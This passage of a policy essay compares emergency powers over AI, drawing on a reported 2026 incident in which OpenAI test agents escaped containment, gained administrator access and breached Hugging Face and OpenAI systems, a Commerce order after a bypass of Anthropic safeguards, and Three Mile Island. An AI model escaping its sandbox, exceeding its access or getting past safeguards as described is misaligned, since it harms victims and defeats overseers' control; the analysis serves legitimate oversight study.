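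The outside investigators published their review on August 26, 38 days after OpenAI began stopping the tests. They studied only the agents' behavior up to July 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response, so the times for July 19 and afterwards come only from OpenAI. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the material and warned that those agents had made mistakes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for releasing the records.

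### When a public authority could have acted

No authority could therefore have named OpenAI in an order before July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and even that date was possible only if OpenAI contacted the government immediately. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks* relays a Bloomberg report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had informed law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when. On July 23 a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, but did not say on which day, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

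The FBI apparently heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it, according to a Reuters report cited in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. The FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), so the public doesn't know what the bureau learned or when.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that, days after OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers proposed creating a legal power to order a shutdown. Assuming someone already had that power, a president who decided within an hour on July 20 and a board that took until July 21 would both have been telling OpenAI to stop tests it was already stopping. An order could still have sped up the shutdown of the internal model, but the shutdown took days,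 so a board would also have had time to issue one. OpenAI's list of key events includes no new attack after July 19.

Suppose instead that the FBI had alerted the president, or a board on call, on the evening of July 11. The agents would still be on Hugging Face's systems for more than a day and a half, so an effective order would have been valuable. But it would have been unclear whom to order. The president could have guessed, or told every large developer to stop its agents.

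Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week, nobody had publicly ruled out a Chinese origin, so guessing where the model came from would have been dangerous.

A general shutdown would have cut off service to a great many customers, including companies using AI to defend themselves. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The shutdown would not have stopped this work, because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's requests and it was running an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on its own computers. Other victims may not be prepared to do the same.

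Cutting off the outside services the agents were using was another way to limit the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face did this on July 13 by contacting Modal, a cloud computing company, which locked the agents out of a customer's rented computer. Hugging Face didn't need an official's order to contact Modal, though an order might have helped if Modal had refused.

### The warnings before the attack

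OpenAI had better opportunities to prevent the breach than anyone had to stop it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5, after a server failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet about three hours after the first new run began.

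Slow decisions are hard to blame for any of this. On June 27 the staff on call made the wrong decision, and on July 7 the company lifted a pause too early. Deciding to restart a system after a fault benefits from some deliberation, because somebody has to ask whether the repair has removed the cause. The incident managers did not yet understand how important the agents' message board was. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

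If OpenAI had been required to report the July 5 incident within 48 hours, the limit that California's panel has proposed, the report would have been due on the evening of July 7. That was about an hour before the new runs began and more than three days before the first harm to Hugging Face, so a board that needed 24 hours could have acted before that harm occurred.

It might still not have acted. The incident might not have counted as reportable, since OpenAI then saw it as a problem with its own server. The members might also have accepted the engineers' assurance that they had fixed the problem. A president would have faced the same uncertainty, with no obvious advantage in resolving it.

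### The Medicare portal

A second OpenAI incident took much longer to come to light. On June 18 one of the company's AI systems accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days, depending on which day in August OpenAI discovered the incident, and reporting took between 10 and 40. If the government had then left the decision to a board that took a week, this would have added about 8 percent to the 84 days that had already passed. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the reporting delay came after OpenAI had discovered the incident. A legal deadline for telling the affected government would have shortened that delay, regardless of who could order a shutdown.

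### A faster incident

Supporters of executive speed can reply that Hugging Face was lucky. According to Schneier's post, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. But the agents had far more access than they used, including credentials for production databases and administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Agents trying to destroy data, instead of looking for clues about a test, could have done much more harm.

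OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to high-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. People familiar with the attack told Bloomberg that a skilled human would have needed about two weeks. Participation in the attack also grew quickly, from about 20 percent of the agents on the message board when one first extracted data from Hugging Face to more than 90 percent roughly half a day later.

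At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators, and the attack lost much of its strength. Nobody has explained why they stopped, though Wijk and colleagues think an outside process, which they could not identify, probably killed them. If the agents had kept running until Hugging Face shut them out the next day, the damage might have been considerably worse.

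There is also little reason to expect containment to hold next time. AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

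The next incident could also be much easier to attribute. If a model that millions of people use starts attacking hospitals, its developer may be known within minutes, and the 13 hours become the relevant deadline. A board that needs 24 hours would miss it, while an official who decides in one hour would leave the developer 12 hours to carry out the order. The time taken to decide could then determine whether the damage is serious, which is the strongest argument for executive speed that the breach provides.

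But this is an argument against slow boards more than against boards in general, since members who were on call and could decide in two hours would still leave the developer 11 hours.

### How quickly a company can stop its own agents

Some harm will happen too quickly for a president or an on-call board to stop. On July 19, agents were already attacking OpenAI's network when the company's monitoring tool raised an alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service. After just under four hours, they had taken control of an underlying machine. OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the tests at any moment, but did not begin to do so until five and a half hours after the alert. A president would have had to learn of the problem from those staff before acting.

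In a letter of July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". OpenAI has since set itself two 30-minute limits, which are easy to mistake for a measured time to stop an agent:

- When its monitors pick up concerning behavior, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
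- When an alert is serious enough to page the teams and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

If both periods run in full, staff could take an hour to order a pause, and the agents would then still have to be stopped. OpenAI has not published a measured time for stopping them. The monitoring covers training runs, tests and coding work inside the company, and OpenAI is still extending it. These limits are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the company could switch off a model that its customers are using.

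OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not check this, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The new rule on pausing tests is probably the more important change, because it sets out what staff must do when they are unsure. On June 27, staff knew that the activity was real and let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

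## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, although nobody had reported an attack that used either of them. It is the clearest example so far of executive emergency action against an AI model that people were already using. One cabinet secretary signed a letter, the models were withdrawn the same evening, and restoring them took almost three weeks. No government is publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to do anything during the Hugging Face breach a month later.

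### From the launch to the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

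The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes several calls that followed between senior officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a license to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

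Under the order, Americans could still use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

In an open letter dated June 14, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26. On June 26, he let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when he lifted the controls on both models. It began to return on July 1, after nearly 19 days offline.

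### How one letter could do this

Lutnick used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

An *"is informed" letter* is a private written notice from BIS telling one company that, effective immediately, it needs a license for a transaction that did not need one before. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never for a restriction as broad as one on all foreign nationals everywhere.

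Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for "specific exports" when there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement is closer to a ban than to a permit system.

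The second is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

The statute, whose text is on FindLaw, limits this power to technology that the government has identified through a separate process, in which the president leads several agencies and the public can comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

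Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that an "is informed" letter does not require the formal sign-off from other departments that a license application does. His answer is reasonable under the military-intelligence regulation, which does not require anyone else's consent, but it does not explain how the two models became an identified technology under § 4817.

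Commerce didn't have to write a rule first, hold a hearing or publish its reasons because Congress had exempted it. The Administrative Procedure Act normally makes federal agencies take public comments on new rules, governs their formal hearings and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act removes export controls from nearly all of this, including the sections on judicial review, as the text in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* makes clear. (The exemption probably does not cancel the comment period in § 4817, which comes from the export statute itself.)

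So Lutnick was using a kind of pre-authorized emergency power, though one badly specified for this purpose. Congress and BIS had decided in advance who could act and what measure they could use. But the trigger was an "unacceptable risk" that the same department would assess, and there was no expiry.

Anthropic's remedies were poor:

- It could apply for a license and try to overcome the presumption of denial.
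- It could appeal within 45 days to the under secretary who runs BIS, unless the order fell into one of the categories that Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* excludes from appeal. That official was Kessler, who would have been reconsidering a letter signed by his own boss.
- It could sue, but the exemption closed off the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. It would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.
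- It could negotiate, which is what it did.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal-technology platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

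### Whether using a model is an export

When a person in France types a question into Fable 5, they receive text, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, never leave Anthropic's servers. This raises the question of whether Anthropic has exported anything.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country.

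Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from a model as a release of the model. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

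Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to do this if the law already covered them.

One decent reply for Commerce is that access gradually transfers some of the technology through *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard essay answers that a rival can also laboriously extract technology from object code, which the rules don't restrict.

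The other reply, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that the model's answers can count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions that help someone build a cyberweapon might qualify, and the user certainly receives them. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no dangerous category of answers.

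The legal case for the order is strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone affected. Locking out the engineers was still bad policy, because some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Neither view made any difference on the evening of June 12, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually obey a letter that cites a plausible statute and argue about it afterwards. A doubtful legal basis therefore does not slow the executive down much.

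### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick told Anthropic that he feared the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave the company no evidence of this.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein relays it, Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyberweapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Sacks said, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. He accused the company of putting the availability of its consumer product ahead of safety.

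The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers. In July, Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. That evaluation does not appear to be public.

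Anthropic first responded the same night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that the weaknesses found with the bypass were few, minor and already known. It added that other public models could find them without a bypass.

At the end of June, Anthropic added that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

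Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused a request also conflicts with the account of a source familiar with Anthropic, who told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. Both versions could be roughly true if the officials made their request that Friday, during the calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. In that case, Anthropic would have refused after about an hour of argument, which is much less damning than refusing after a week.

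### Speed

The executive acted quickly. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so the executive took at most about three days to decide, assuming Amazon tested the released version, and may have taken a few hours. Carrying out the decision took hours. OpenAI needed days in July to shut down every version of an internal model, so the Anthropic case is encouraging evidence that a developer can withdraw a public product quickly.

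The benefit of this speed is less clear. The full process in § 4817, with several agencies and a comment period, would probably have taken months and been useless in a real emergency. But an on-call board that took 24 hours to decide would have acted on Saturday evening instead of Friday evening.

Waiting that day would have risked somebody else finding the bypass and doing serious damage with it before Saturday night. The risk was close to zero if Anthropic is right, since an attacker could have used another model, and higher if Sacks is right, though the public had already had access for three days. A board would have needed to hear the company in private to avoid publicizing the bypass, but a private hearing is easy enough to arrange.

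### Accuracy

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the findings minor, because it planned to list on the stock market within a few months. It had also run its own tests. But anybody with the Amazon report could easily have checked its central claim by trying the same tasks on other models. Anthropic said it had done this for at least one rival model by the night of the order. The government could have done the same within a day, since testing frontier models is part of the job of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of Commerce.

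A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. Only good new evidence would justify reversing such an approval within three days.

If the order was a mistake, how bad it was depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. Under the incremental approach, a government acts only if the model lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Under the capability approach, it acts whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. If Anthropic's tests are sound, the order looks wrong under the incremental approach. The capability approach could justify the order, but it would also have required action against GPT-5.5 and several other models, which the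 government reportedly had no plans to take.

The order has a better defense than either of these. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, which were all that kept the general public from using that ability. Somebody got past part of them within days of the launch. Even if the flaws found in the process were trivial, the partial bypass could still have been alarming because it made a wider one seem more likely. This would also explain why officials worried about Fable 5 and not about a weaker model that could find the same flaws.

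Outside testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way to bypass them. One narrow bypass should therefore only slightly raise the estimated chance that a broad one exists, particularly since the company had predicted that people would find narrow ones.

Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The government could argue that this proves there was something to fix, while Anthropic describes the blocked behavior as routine defensive work. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they thought so of the old safeguards, experts in Lutnick's own department thought well of the product he took offline, though he may not have had their opinion on June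 12.

### Breadth

The order was far broader than the danger it cited. The regulation covers military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals in general, including Canadian accountants and German students. Commerce could reply that an agency in Beijing can easily pose as an accountant in Canada, so a list of forbidden countries would have achieved little. That is fair, but it suggests that the order should not have been based on nationality at all. An order to block hacking-related requests until Anthropic had fixed the bypass would have dealt with the stated danger while letting most customers keep working.

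It is particularly hard to understand why the order included Mythos 5. Its users were trusted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. When Commerce began to relax the controls, it started with these partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter, in which Lutnick said appropriate safeguards were in place. He could probably have exempted many of the same organizations on the first day. They went two weeks without a tool they used to defend computer systems, and Axios reports that the loss also weakened US allies' cyber capabilities.

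Lutnick may not have intended a worldwide shutdown, since the letter allowed Americans to keep access. But before he signed it, somebody should have asked Anthropic whether it could tell Americans from foreigners. That question belongs on a short checklist for emergency orders, like the nurses' check of a blood type in Holmes's essay.

Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to a competitor, which limited the damage from the order, though Mondaq (2026) warned that businesses whose software called the two models automatically might face interruptions. The same order would have done much more damage if there had been only one capable model on the market.

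### Exit

Lutnick's letter had no expiry date, and the department could keep the order in force without outside approval. Six days after the order took effect, four members of Congress asked what criteria would end it, on what timeline, and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The restrictions ended through private negotiation, and the terms covered more than repairing the bypass. In a June 30 letter reported in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised expanded early access for government testers, dedicated staff and significant computing power for government research. It had been cooperating with the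 government for nearly two years, so it might have offered much of this anyway. Some of it is good safety policy. But a company whose main product is offline is in no position to refuse, and an official with an open-ended order can ask for things that no statute requires.

If the order had been set to lapse after a week unless a board ratified it, Commerce would have had to show the board its evidence by June 19. The board might well have renewed the controls on Fable 5 until the new filter was ready. It would probably have released Mythos 5 to the trusted partners then, a week earlier than Lutnick did.

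The order's effects outlasted it. Sharing models with the government before release is voluntary under the executive order of June 2, but the use of an emergency power made it much harder for companies to refuse. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners approved by the administration. OpenAI cautioned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026). When a congressman asked in July what would happen if the next company didn't volunteer, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

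Limiting the release of GPT-5.6 also did not prevent the Hugging Face breach two weeks later, because controls on who may buy access to a model do not apply to the developer's own tests.

### Caution, error or pretext

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the best case for the order as ordinary caution. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), he describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice because the government stops the export first and settles the technical questions later. Hoefer adds that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof can mean acting too late.

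This argument holds for the first few days. It is weaker for a hosted model than for a shipment of chips, because the developer can still cut off access later, although it can't recover what attackers have already learned. The argument also depends on somebody promptly settling the technical questions. Here the department that issued the order settled them in private and at its own pace. A cautious official who was unsure of the facts on Friday could have put an end date on the letter.

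The suspicion that the order was a pretext comes mostly from what happened before June. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", in effect a national security blacklisting of an American firm. Anthropic sued, and dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google supported it in a letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Given this history and a secret letter directed at only one company with no evidence attached, it is easy to see why Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic.

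But several facts count against the idea that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The report that prompted it came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Hegseth did not sign the letter, and nobody has shown that he asked for it. Commerce restored both models in under three weeks, when it could have left license applications pending for months. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, though it had good reason to be polite while it was trying to get its models back.

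The request to OpenAI is only limited evidence against a vendetta. It suggests that the administration was worried about the hacking abilities of new models in general, but the administration only asked OpenAI, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Some of that difference may come from timing, since it is easier to ask a company to delay a launch than to undo one. The request also came after two weeks of complaints that Anthropic had been singled out, when treating a competitor similarly had become politically useful.

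The evidence is not enough to determine whether the order was a pretext. Most likely, officials were sincerely worried, did too little checking, and gave a company they already distrusted less benefit of the doubt than they would have given another. If so, they acted out of caution but made the order too broad, and probably left it in force too long. Hostility could have contributed to both errors without being the purpose of the order.

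Commerce's records from the week of June 9 could change this assessment. If they show that CAISI compared Fable 5 with other models before Lutnick signed and found the bypass unusually dangerous, the order would look much more justified. If nobody made the comparison, the order was careless. If officials made it, got the same result Anthropic reports, and sent the letter anyway, pretext would become the most plausible explanation.

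## Three Mile Island and the nuclear commission chairman's emergency power

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is a better test of how a board copes with a fast crisis than the two AI episodes of 2026, which involved no oversight board. In March 1979 the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to advise the state's governor, within hours, on whether to evacuate people living near the damaged reactor. They did it so badly that a presidential commission proposed abolishing the board, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter transferred its emergency powers to the chairman. This is the strongest historical case that a board can fail in an emergency, though much of the failure came from bad information that would have misled one person just as easily.

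The accident began early on Wednesday, March 28. A valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, which would otherwise have prevented the damage to the core. No decision by the commissioners could have helped, because the worst was over before they understood it. NRC staff reached the plant within hours, but the agency took about two days to understand how badly the core was damaged.

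The main question for the commissioners was evacuation. They could only advise on it, since the decision belonged to the governor, Richard Thornburgh.

### The morning of March 30

Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, reconstructs that Friday almost hour by hour. At 7:10 a.m. the plant's operators began venting radioactive gas to relieve pressure in a tank. At about 8:00 a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems per hour 130 feet above the exhaust stack, while the reading at the edge of the site was 14 millirems per hour. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and 1,200 is roughly ten times what a resident then received from natural sources in a year.

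An NRC official in Bethesda, Maryland, had wrongly heard that the company planned to vent gas continuously. He estimated that this would produce a radiation level of 1,200 millirems per hour on the ground at the plant's north gate. By coincidence, a colleague in Harrisburg phoned at almost the same moment to ask about a reading of 1,200.

The senior staff in Bethesda took the two figures for the same thing and agreed without dissent to recommend an evacuation. They did not check with the NRC's people at the plant. Harold Denton, who ran the office responsible for reactor safety, tried to reach the commissioners for approval, failed, and went ahead without it. At about 9:15 his colleague Harold Collins told Pennsylvania's emergency agency to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind of the plant.

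The commissioners met in Washington at about 9:30, with the staff in Bethesda on a speakerphone. They didn't know what had caused the release, how long it had lasted, how much radiation had left the site, or what the weather was like. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

Thornburgh had never heard of Collins and wanted to know whether he spoke for the NRC. When Thornburgh reached Hendrie, about an hour after Collins's call, Hendrie couldn't tell him why Collins had recommended an evacuation. Hendrie suggested that people downwind within five miles stay indoors for the time being, which effectively overruled the staff.

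The commissioners then agreed informally that pregnant women and small children should leave if they reasonably could. Hendrie passed this on some time after 11:20, and at 12:30 Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 3,500 of them left. In all, about 144,000 people within 15 miles left at some point during the crisis, about half of them that day. Investigators later estimated that nobody in the general public received more than 70 millirems from the whole accident.

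### How much of this was the board's fault

A handful of senior officials, not the board, made the worst mistake of the morning when they recommended evacuating out to ten miles. They decided in about a quarter of an hour, without a vote, because they thought delay was dangerous. They acted much as supporters of executive speed would want officials to act. Walker considers the recommendation judicious given what they knew, but their information was wrong, and the slower board stopped the recommendation from going further. Thornburgh feared that a mass evacuation would kill and injure people, particularly hospital patients and the elderly.

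Carter's information was little better than the commissioners', although he knew much more about radiation than most presidents. He had served in the US Navy's nuclear program and had once helped dismantle the core of a damaged reactor in Canada. When he phoned Hendrie that morning, he said that if the NRC was in doubt about evacuation, it would be good to err on the side of safety. Soon afterwards, he agreed with Thornburgh that the state had been right not to order an evacuation.

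That morning, in Bethesda, Denton supported the evacuation. Carter then sent him to the plant, where he arrived at about 2 p.m. and could talk directly to the engineers. By evening he was telling Thornburgh that there was no need for an immediate evacuation. This is close to an experiment, because the main difference between morning and evening was the quality of Denton's information. Carter had also made Denton his personal representative, which helped by giving the governor one person to listen to. Within hours Thornburgh trusted him more than anyone else at the NRC.

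Collective decision-making did cause some of the harm. More than two hours passed between Collins's call and firm advice from the board. If the staff had been right about the radiation, somebody standing at the gate for two hours would have received 2,400 millirems, not far below the 3,000 that the NRC then allowed a nuclear worker in three months. The alarm was false, so the delay did little damage. At the 14 millirems per hour actually measured at the boundary, the two-hour dose would have been at most 28 millirems.

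Even this delay had little to do with voting, since the commissioners took no formal vote on either piece of advice. They were mostly waiting for facts. Their more serious failings were organizational. They had no procedure for reviewing and deciding on staff recommendations, and nobody had settled whether the staff could advise a governor without them. They also spent time on work that one competent press officer could have done. That afternoon, three of the five drafted a press release about the risk of a meltdown and debated whether it sounded too optimistic.

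Over the weekend, some NRC officials calculated that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel would soon contain enough oxygen to explode. They were wrong, and they ignored correct information from the reactor's manufacturer and from some of their own staff. The commissioners started preparing new evacuation advice. On Sunday, experts at several national laboratories and two other reactor manufacturers confirmed that the oxygen could not form, and the commissioners never issued the advice. A chairman acting alone could well have issued it on Saturday.

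### From abolishing the board to strengthening its chairman

Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission blamed the accident largely on people rather than equipment: badly trained operators, confusing procedures, and a regulator that focused more on licensing plants than on overseeing how they ran. It found a serious lack of communication among the regulator's five commissioners, their staff in Bethesda and the people at the plant. The commissioners were also unsure of their role. The report doubted that a group of five was suited to managing an emergency, or even the agency.

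It recommended replacing all five with a single administrator in the executive branch, whom the president could dismiss at any time. A separate committee of up to 15 people would examine how well the agency and the industry were doing, but could not block the administrator's orders.

Parts of this proposal had little to do with the emergency. If a five-member board is bad at running an accident response, it can be relieved of that task and keep the rest. Two of the legislators responsible for the NRC expressed similar doubts at an October 1979 hearing, recorded in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). Senator Gary Hart was not convinced that the agency's problems justified losing a board's diversity of views. Representative Jonathan Bingham thought the trouble lay mostly with the staff, many of whom had come from the NRC's predecessor,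 which had both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

Carter kept the board but gave its chairman more power. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a fact sheet for the press, said that the response to a nuclear emergency should not be "managed by a committee". The law at the time did not let the commissioners delegate their emergency powers to the chairman or any other member, so no politically accountable official had the authority to speak for the NRC when a governor phoned for advice. Hendrie had done so anyway, but he was improvising. The fact sheet did not claim that the new plan would have prevented the accident, calling that question too speculative.

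Congress addressed the bad information separately, in a law of June 30, 1980, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The law required the NRC to set up instant and uninterrupted voice communication between every licensed reactor and NRC headquarters. Given what went wrong on March 30, this phone line may have been more useful than the new powers.

### What section 3 gives the chairman

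The emergency power occupies one short section, the third, of White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980). It has four parts:

- The chairman takes over all of the board's functions in an emergency "concerning a particular facility or materials" that the NRC licenses or regulates. He can declare the emergency, issue orders, decide specific policies, and advise officials and the public.
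- He may delegate some or all of this to another commissioner or to the staff.
- He must follow the board's policy guidelines. He must also tell the other members what he is doing, to the extent that the emergency allows.
- When the emergency is over, he must give the board a complete and timely report.

This is a pre-authorized emergency power held inside an oversight board. The members deliberate in advance, when they write the guidelines and approve the plans for various kinds of accident. Once an accident begins, one person decides. The chairman can delegate to staff, so that person may be an engineer on duty at three in the morning, who would be faster than a president whose aides have to wake him and explain the technical basics.

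Section 3 is weakest on when the emergency power begins and ends. It does not define an emergency or set a time limit. It also does not require ratification by the other members, who receive a report but have no power to reject it. Section 1 lets a majority decide whether a doubtful matter counts as policy and therefore belongs to the board, but section 3 applies "notwithstanding" section 1. The majority could probably change the guidelines that bind the chairman, but it is unclear whether it could vote to end an emergency that he insisted was continuing.

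This is tolerable for a reactor accident, because the emergency concerns one plant and engineers can usually agree on when the reactor is cool and stable. An AI incident may have no such obvious end, because copies of a model could still be running somewhere, or somebody might find another way around its safeguards. The June order against Anthropic showed how useful an open-ended restriction can be to the official who imposed it.

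### The other commissioners' objections

Most of the commissioners disliked Carter's plan. *Statement of John F. Ahearne, Chairman, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* sets out their objections. Ahearne, who had replaced Hendrie as chairman, delivered it to a congressional committee on the board's behalf but made clear that he disagreed. He would have preferred a single administrator. Hendrie took no part in preparing the statement, so it represented the other three members.

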